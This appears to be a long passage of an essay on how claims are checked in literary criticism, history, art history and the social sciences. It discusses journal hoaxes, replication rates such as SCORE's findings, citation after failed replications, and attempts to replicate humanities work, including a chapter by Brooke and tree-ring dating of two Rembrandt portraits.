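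A reading can be tested by whether it wins agreement, but Armstrong knew that critics may win people over by tricks or pressure. Davidson had more faith in agreement. She argued that readers understand texts alike too often for coincidence, and that conditions outside the text vary too much to explain it, so the explanation must lie mainly in the text. Her argument, which resembles Tucker's about historians, is convincing when readers with little else in common agree, as when people all over the world see that Mr Collins is pompous. It is weaker for professional critics, because Fish's student found that the same few routines worked in every classroom.

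### Kramnick on getting it right

Jonathan Kramnick, a professor of English at Yale, looks for the missing standard in critics' skill. His *Criticism and Truth* (2023) treats close reading as a kind of writing whose central skill is quotation, according to a review of the same title by Granell Sales (2024). A critic who works a poet's words into a sentence has to make the grammar, sense and tone fit, and the poet's words limit what the sentence can say. Summarizing a plot takes a similar skill, because the critic has to select events without distorting the story.

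Kramnick borrows Gilbert Ryle's idea that a skilled person's intelligence is in the performance itself. On this view, a critic who quotes and describes a text well already knows something about it, and the critic's statement is true if its words fit the text. Kramnick doesn't ask for replication, because each sentence that quotes the text is a unique mixture of the critic's words with the author's.

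Kramnick thinks Fish made skill depend too much on the community. Weavers may judge one another's bags, but a weaver also has to handle the thread, just as a critic has to handle the sonnet. Kramnick still leaves the judging to experienced critics, especially in peer review. He says they share intuitions about which descriptions are apt.

Reviewers have found this the weakest part of the book. Granell Sales complains that Kramnick never defines or explains these intuitions. Anker (2024), in *A Reactionary Turn in Literary Studies*, admires the book's writing and range of examples, but objects that Kramnick claims scientific standing for criticism while leaving its verification "intuitive". Anker also thinks Kramnick is too content with how critics already work, at a time when they disagree bitterly.

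The objection about intuition is serious, because bite-mark examiners also shared a training and trusted their eyes. Kramnick's best answer is that quotation puts some of the evidence on the page, where a reader can check whether the critic has misquoted the text or left out an awkward next line. The juror who listened to a dentist had no equally simple check. But accurate quotation is only part of what Kramnick means by fit. Raine and Hirsch both quoted "forests" correctly but disagreed about whether "fallen" or "orderly" describes the word better.

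### The hoaxes

If trained judgement is the final check on a reading, it matters how good that judgement is. Hoaxers have tried to find out by sending journals articles they thought were worthless.

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal that claimed to draw political lessons from quantum gravity. Sokal had deliberately filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics, and he revealed the hoax within weeks. The journal did not use outside referees at the time, and its editors said they had asked for cuts that Sokal refused to make. The hoax showed that the editors would publish a physicist's claims about physics without asking another physicist, but a single case could not show how often such things happen.

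James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose tried a larger hoax. They wrote 20 papers and sent them to journals in gender studies and related fields. By the time they revealed the project in October 2018, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of those. They had abandoned six after rejections, and the other seven were under review or waiting to be sent out again. One published paper reported invented observations of sexual behaviour among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon. Another accepted paper reworked part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as feminist theory.

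Haufe (2023) argues in *The Hoax and the Humanities* that the 2018 hoax illustrates a serious problem in the humanities. Critics of the hoax objected that it had no control group. The hoaxers did not send comparable papers to journals in other fields, so nobody can tell from their results whether the journals they chose were unusually careless. Journals in other fields have also accepted bad papers. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fake, badly flawed paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. The paper was accepted by 157 of them and rejected by 98.

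Acceptance by a journal, like surviving criticism, is evidence of quality only if good papers are accepted more often than bad ones. A hoax shows only how often bad papers are accepted, and the 2018 hoaxers submitted no honest papers for comparison.

It is also unclear how bad all the papers were. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz later reconstructed the project and found that the hoaxers had learned to write acceptable articles by following referees' advice, and an argument can be sound even if its author is insincere. Lagerspetz also found that the papers did better if they claimed to report data, and that more influential journals were more likely to reject them. Referees in most fields assume that authors have not invented their data, so invented data can deceive even a careful referee.

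The hoaxes are weak evidence about how critics judge readings of poems, because none of the journals that accepted these papers was mainly a journal of literary criticism. A referee can also check a quotation from Blake much more easily than whether somebody really watched dogs in Portland.

Acceptance by a journal also comes very early, before other scholars have had a chance to endorse, criticize or reuse a paper. It usually means that an editor and a few referees thought the paper worth publishing, which is less than saying that its claims are true. After the dog-park paper was published, readers mocked it online and journalists began to ask about its supposed author, which exposed the hoax and forced the hoaxers to end their project early.

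An editor may reasonably publish two readings of a literary text that cannot both be right. Raine and Hirsch published conflicting readings of "The Tyger", and later critics discussed both, sometimes defending one and sometimes rejecting both. This shows that critics found both readings worth discussing, but it cannot show that both are true.

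## What happens when accepted claims are replicated?

Unlike critics interpreting "The Tyger," social scientists can often repeat a published study with new people or new data. This lets them measure how often the claims that referees approved hold up.

In April 2026, the 865 researchers of a project called SCORE published such a measurement. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to economics and psychology, and tested some of these claims in several ways.

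Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, used independently collected data to test 274 claims from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review each plan beforehand. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same pattern. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from about 6% to 1%.

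The 49% figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some decline was also likely even if the original researchers made no mistakes, because the project repeated only positive results. Some of those results were partly due to luck, which a second study will not usually have.

Publication is also a weak form of acceptance. The modelling paper *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* notes that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years. SCORE therefore shows roughly how reliable claims are when an editor and a few referees have approved them, not how often a field's settled views are right.

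More widely accepted claims may hold up better, but researchers have often not checked them. In 2005 John Ioannidis examined 45 clinical studies that had each been cited more than 1,000 times and had reported that a treatment worked. Later research supported 20 of them, contradicted seven, and found weaker effects than another seven had reported. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* reports that only 24 of its 89 highly cited studies had a suitable replication.

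SCORE's researchers also reanalysed the original data from 100 papers. For each paper, at least five analysts worked separately on the original question, and each chose a reasonable method. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect 24% of the time, and reached the opposite conclusion 2% of the time. So competent people can disagree about what the evidence shows even when they share all of it, as scholars in the humanities usually do.

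### Can experts tell which claims will fail?

Two teams in the project asked people to predict which claims would replicate. One had small groups discuss each claim in a structured way, and the other ran a market in which people bet on the results. The predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time by each team's best-performing measure. Choosing the best measure slightly overstates the forecasters' accuracy, but they clearly did better than chance. If forecasters are right 76% of the time whether or not a claim would replicate, a claim's chance of replicating rises from 49% to about 75% given a favourable forecast and falls to about 23% given an unfavourable one.

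Social scientists' success in forecasting which results will replicate shows that careful readers can notice weaknesses that referees missed or tolerated. This is encouraging for philosophers and critics, who nearly always have to judge claims without running an experiment. But replications check the forecasts, and years of earlier replications had taught social scientists to look for warning signs such as small samples and surprising results. Philosophers have had no comparable feedback about which of their arguments look good but are not. The forecasters also had an easier question, since they had to predict only whether an effect would appear again, not whether the original explanation was correct.

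Journals publish many doubtful results even though experts can often spot them. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy suggested in 2021 that this happens because referees lower their standards when a result is interesting. Their suggestion fits Murray Davis's argument that theories spread by contradicting what people take for granted. If referees do this, we would expect that the most popular claims are not the most reliable.

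### What do citations measure?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this prediction with three earlier replication projects. According to *Pandora's Box*, 39% of the studies replicated in the psychology project, 61% in economics, and 62% in a project on papers from *Nature* and *Science*. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than those that replicated. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

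The size of the gap is uncertain. The project on *Nature* and *Science* covered only 21 papers, eight of which failed to replicate, so a few famous ones can change the average a lot. One of the eight was a much-discussed 2013 paper reporting that reading a few pages of literary fiction makes people better at recognizing other people's feelings. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* states that citations do not predict replicability in either direction. A 2023 study of over 14,000 psychology papers also found no connection. However, it estimated replicability with a machine-learning model, and SCORE found that none of the three automated methods it tried was consistently effective.

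There is therefore only weak evidence that unreliable papers are cited more than reliable ones, and little evidence of the reverse. If true and false claims are cited equally often, even a high citation count is no evidence that a claim is true.

Citation patterns also change slowly after a replication contradicts a finding. In 2021 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues studied four psychological findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. One was that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. After the replications, favourable citations of the original studies fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, only about half defended the original.

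Studies of more papers have also found small effects. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average, with the decline growing over time. Paul von Hippel had looked at 98 papers from 2008 and estimated a decline of only 5% to 9%, too small to distinguish from no decline.

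Total citation counts may understate how far researchers have changed their minds, because a paper can still be cited as an example of a failure. Hardwicke and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying each citation as favourable or unfavourable, and they still found little change. Researchers could reasonably go on believing a result after a failed replication if they had an answer to it. Researchers who never mentioned the failure gave readers no way to tell whether they had an answer or did not know about it.

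News of a failed replication spreads even more slowly outside a field. *Crisis, Confidence, and the Limits of Replication* (Brown, 2024) describes a 2010 study of 42 volunteers, which reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks. In 2015 another team tried it with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or behaviour, though the poses did make people say they felt more powerful. The first author of the original paper said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real. A talk by one of her co-authors has since passed 69 million views.

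### How citation spreads mistakes

A claim can also become accepted through citation even when published evidence already counts against it. For example, many researchers believed that beta-amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discussed this belief and 675 citations among them.

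Of the ten early papers with relevant data, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Review articles, which contained no new data, passed the claim on to many more readers, and some authors cited a paper's hypothesis as though the paper had established it. In the models of publication bias, a field comes to believe something false because contrary results go unpublished. Here the contrary results had been published, but hardly anyone cited them. A reader who counted supporting papers would have found hundreds, most of which added nothing to the one laboratory's evidence.

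Greenberg showed that the claim had far more authority than the data justified, not that it was false. His method does not need an experiment, so it would work equally well in the humanities. Someone could trace the citations for a much-repeated claim in philosophy or history and count the separate arguments or documents they lead to.

A simpler check is to look up a reference and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A 2015 review of such checks in medical journals found mistakes in about a quarter of references, and about half of these were serious. Aaron Cumberledge, Neal Smith and Benjamin Riley found in 2023 that such mistakes are also common in leading history journals. They were not history professors, so they may have misjudged some references. They also left out sources in other languages and references to more than 100 pages.

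The historian Eric Hobsbawm popularized a claim about the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. He wrote that the troops sent against them greatly outnumbered "the army which Wellington took into the Peninsula in 1808" to fight Napoleon's forces in Portugal and Spain. Brown lists this among historical "facts" that turned out to be wrong. Later writers made the error worse by dropping the date, which made it seem that Britain had more soldiers fighting Luddites than fighting Napoleon in the Peninsula. By 1812 Wellington commanded tens of thousands of British soldiers there. The economic historian Anton Howes collected examples of the mistake in 2017.

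Anyone with access to a library could have compared the numbers, but few people did, probably because the claim is striking and little depends on it. A writer who uses the claim to show how frightened the government was could remove it without changing the argument, so no later work failed because the claim was false.

### The case for repeating work in the humanities

The philosopher Rik Peels and the research methodologist Lex Bouter have argued since 2018 that scholars in the humanities should deliberately repeat important studies. They distinguish three ways of doing so:

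- A *reproduction* analyses the same sources again by the same method.
- A *direct replication* keeps the method but adds new sources.
- A *conceptual replication* adds new sources and also changes the method somewhat.

Peels and Bouter think replicating work in the humanities would correct mistakes, make sound results more trustworthy, and show scholars which assumptions they had relied on. They argue that such replication is possible because much of the humanities is empirical. Historians, linguists and archaeologists collect evidence and draw conclusions from it, as scientists do.

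A defence of their view on Social Science Space (2018) gives several examples of studies that scholars have replicated or could replicate. One is the finding that Augustine was influenced by Gnosticism and then moved away from it, which later research confirmed. Another is the decipherment of Egyptian hieroglyphs, which the Rosetta Stone made easier because it carries the same text in Greek. Neither is a very good example of replication. Augustine himself describes his years among the Manichaeans, a sect close to Gnosticism, so historians could hardly have missed them. The Rosetta Stone provided new evidence, but nobody was repeating an earlier study.

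A better example comes from 1857, when many people doubted that anyone could read Assyrian cuneiform. The Royal Asiatic Society in London gave four scholars copies of the same long inscription. They worked separately and submitted sealed translations, which a committee compared. The translations agreed closely enough to convince most doubters. The four had learned from one another's publications, so they might have shared some mistakes, but they could not have produced the same story about the same king by guessing.

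Sarah de Rijcke, Bart Penders and Britt Holbrook, who study how research works, object that the humanities often seek meaning instead of truth. They say that scholars of medieval literature need a continuing supply of competing readings, and that demanding agreement would be harmful. Peels and his colleagues answer that many claims in the humanities are true or false. They add that even where several readings are acceptable, someone can check whether the evidence supports a particular one. Their answer is right for claims about the Luddites and for a critic's claim that Blake never used "forests" in a certain sense, but searching for the word again cannot show whether Blake's tiger is evil.

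The objectors also worry that funders who come to treat replication as the mark of good research may regard fields that cannot replicate as inferior. Rulkens, Stols-Witlox and Bouter, in *Replication as Epistemic Opportunity for the Humanities*, reply that replicability should be an opportunity and not "a requirement for quality". This is a sensible policy, but it only partly answers the worry, because the people who propose replication do not control how funders use the idea.

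The Utrecht historians Pim Huijnen and Pieter Huistra take a position in between. They favour reproductions, in which a historian works backwards from a colleague's footnotes to see how the sources led to the conclusions. But they think historians' backgrounds are part of how they come to know the past, so no two historians, "except perhaps identical twins", should be expected to answer a question in the same way. Peels, Pear and colleagues (2024), in *Replication in the Humanities in Action*, call this view somewhat extreme. The view does seem too strong for history as a whole, since Catholic and Protestant historians agree that the Donation of Constantine is a forgery.

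Brown offers a way to narrow the disagreement by separating three parts of a historian's work. Historians establish facts, such as the date Germany invaded Poland, choose some of those facts to make an account of what happened, and explain why it happened. Two historians should agree on the date, but they may choose different facts, and they may permanently disagree about whether the Treaty of Versailles or the weakness of German politics did more to cause the war. Replication is therefore most useful for facts, which historians already find easiest to settle, and least useful for explanations.

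### Repeating a history chapter

Peels and his colleagues tested the idea on a chapter of John Hedley Brooke's *Science and Religion* (1991), a standard work. Brooke asked whether the Protestant Reformation made people more open to new science, and concluded that the evidence was too complicated for a simple yes. The team published a direct and a conceptual replication in the journal *Zygon* in 2024. They *preregistered* each one by posting their questions and methods online before they began, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it gives the answer they hoped for. Brooke joined the project's advisory board, along with Holbrook, one of the main critics of replication in the humanities.

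Hans Van Eyghen led the direct replication, which covered Brooke's discussion of the Merton thesis. This is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 argument that Puritan values encouraged interest in science in seventeenth-century England. Brooke had tested the thesis by counting Puritans among scientists and reading what Puritans wrote about science.

Brooke had relied for the count on Lotte Mulligan's study of early members of the Royal Society, which scientists and their supporters founded in London in 1660. Of 162 members old enough to have taken part in the English Civil Wars, 38 had sided with Parliament and 85 with the king. Mulligan took support for Parliament as a rough sign of Puritan sympathies, and Brooke thought the figures counted against Merton. Van Eyghen's team pointed out that five of the ten most active members had sided with Parliament, and that Parliament's supporters were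 more common among members who did practical science, the kind Merton had emphasized.

The figures cannot settle the question on either reading. About 31% of the members who took sides had supported Parliament, but judging whether that is high requires the corresponding share among educated men of the same age and class who did not join. Strict Puritans may also have stayed away from a society under royal patronage for reasons unrelated to science.

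The team also found that Thomas Sprat's comparison of the reform of science to the reform of the church was weaker evidence than it looked. Sprat, who wrote the Society's first history, was a royalist with little sympathy for Puritans, and he was trying to win support for the Society, so we can learn little from his remark about what motivated Puritans. The team also used the historian Maxine Van de Wetering's study of New England sermons, in which Puritan ministers explained earthquakes by natural causes that God could use as a punishment. They concluded that Brooke was right to deny a special connection between Puritanism and science, but that some of the sources supported Merton more than Brooke had allowed.

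Rachel Pear led the conceptual replication, a study of how Jewish authors responded to Copernicus. Jews had not gone through a Reformation, so if openness to the new astronomy depended on one, few Jewish authors should have been open to it. Pear's team compared five authors. Joseph Delmedigo, who had studied under Galileo, endorsed Copernicus's system in 1629. But in 1708 Tobias Cohen, a physician who welcomed new discoveries in medicine, called Copernicus the "First born of Satan". Some Jews were therefore open to the new science without a Reformation, and acceptance did not simply grow with time. These findings fit Brooke's view that religious affiliation alone explains little.

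This agreement is less independent than it seems. Pear's team worked mainly from three books by modern historians, and historians of the subject had by then largely adopted Brooke's approach. One of these historians, Noah Efron, has described how Brooke's approach reshaped his doctoral research. Another, Brown, also sat on the advisory board. Historians who expect to find many interacting causes tend to find them, so the agreement may partly reflect the influence of Brooke's method.

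### What the team could not repeat

Brooke, like most historians, had not written down his method. Van Eyghen's team had to reconstruct it from the chapter and then ask him whether they were right. They found nearly all of his sources, but they could not repeat the ten years or more of reading that had guided his choices. In an essay about the experience, Brooke writes that he could afterwards identify seven stages in the development of his approach, and that readers of the book could not have seen any of them.

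A laboratory has a similar problem when an experimenter's skill matters, but the original researchers can often train someone else in a few weeks. The team partly solved its problem by consulting Brooke throughout, which made the replication more faithful but less independent. He could correct the replicators if they misunderstood him, but he might also have passed on a mistake that he could not see.

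Brooke also asks what a replication adds to ordinary book reviews. In 1993 the historian Scott Mandelbrote praised Brooke's book but complained that he relied heavily on other historians' work and said too little about the links between science and declining religious belief. Van Eyghen's team noticed a similar gap about thirty years later. Van Eyghen replied that a good replication saves readers from having to find and weigh the reviews. Peels and colleagues add that reviewers do not usually say what they checked, so readers cannot tell whether a footnote went unmentioned because it was correct.

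Those are real advantages, but the replications needed a funded team, whereas Mandelbrote's review needed one scholar. Funding a team seems easiest to justify when many later historians rely on a claim and a reviewer would be unlikely to check it.

### Two portraits of Rembrandt

Peels and Bouter's group also tried replication in art history, where a painting's value can depend on experts' acceptance. Museums in The Hague and Nuremberg own nearly identical portraits of the young Rembrandt. According to Rulkens, van Eyghen and colleagues in *Exploring the strengths and limitations of replication in the humanities*, experts generally thought the Hague portrait was Rembrandt's and the other was a pupil's copy. Then researchers found a preliminary drawing under the paint of the Hague portrait. Rembrandt was not known to make such drawings, and in 1999 and 2000 Edwin Buijsen and Jørgen Wadum published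 a study that reversed the attributions.

In *A replication study in dendrochronology*, part of the new project, Domínguez-Delmás (2025) rechecked the tree-ring dates that Peter Klein worked out for the wooden panels in the 1990s. She reanalysed Klein's measurements, then photographed and remeasured the rings. Both methods confirmed that the wood came from the Baltic region and that the Nuremberg panel came from the same tree as a panel in Amsterdam. She also found that Klein had apparently counted one ring twice and missed another, but the two mistakes cancelled out, so his date for the outermost ring was still right. Counting the experts who accepted the date would not have revealed these mistakes.

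However, tree rings cannot show who painted the pictures. Using Klein's assumptions, Domínguez-Delmás estimated that the Nuremberg tree was felled between 1615 and 1630 and the Hague tree after 1611. Rembrandt or a pupil in his studio could have painted either panel.

The project still needed expert judgement for that question, and Charlotte Rulkens developed a procedure to make that judgement easier to inspect. Rulkens (2026), in *Rembrandt and Rubens Revisited*, calls it an Attribution Expert Consensus Meeting. Experts assess a work by fixed steps that limit their influence on one another and record where they disagree. VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026) describes a trial on an altarpiece in Antwerp. The experts agreed, with an average certainty of 93.8%, that Rubens had painted part of it, but they did not fully agree about which parts.

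The procedure keeps experts from copying one another, but not from making the same mistake. The six dentists who wrongly identified Keith Harward were also confident. To find out whether experts who say they are 94% certain are right 94% of the time, someone would have to test them on paintings whose history is securely documented but unknown to them.

### Could anyone replicate an argument?

Peels and Bouter do not extend their proposal to purely theoretical work, such as most of ethics, metaphysics and epistemology. A philosopher who argues that free will is compatible with determinism has no data for others to collect again. Experimental philosophers have repeated their own studies, but those studies concern how people judge cases.

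The nearest equivalent to a reproduction would be for several philosophers to reconstruct the same argument independently. Each would write out its premises and conclusion, then say whether the conclusion follows and which premise is weakest. Someone else would compare the results, as the committee compared the cuneiform translations. If the reconstructions differed widely, philosophers who cited the argument with approval might not all have been endorsing the same thing. If the reconstructions matched and everyone found the argument valid, readers could be more confident of the reasoning, though not of the premises. Philosophers already do some of this in seminars and commentaries, but they usually know the standard interpretation before they begin.

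A conceptual replication reaches the same conclusion by a different route. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately tried to define which calculations a person could carry out just by following rules. Church used a formal system for describing functions, while Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. No experiment could have shown that either definition was correct, because each was meant to make an informal idea precise. But two arbitrary definitions would be unlikely to match, so the agreement is evidence that both captured the idea.

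Church's definition already agreed with one based on Kurt Gödel's own work, but Gödel still doubted that either covered every possible calculation. Turing's paper convinced him because it analysed what a person does when calculating and argued that a machine could do each step. The agreement between definitions ruled out coincidence, but Gödel also wanted a reason to think that they had not all left out the same thing.

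Independent lines of argument are harder to find in ethics. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and he compared their supporters to people climbing one mountain from different sides. This agreement would be impressive if the theories had been developed independently, but Parfit revised each of them himself before comparing them, and critics objected that he had changed them too much. In a better test, supporters of each theory would state its best version, and what it implies about a list of hard cases, before seeing the others' answers.
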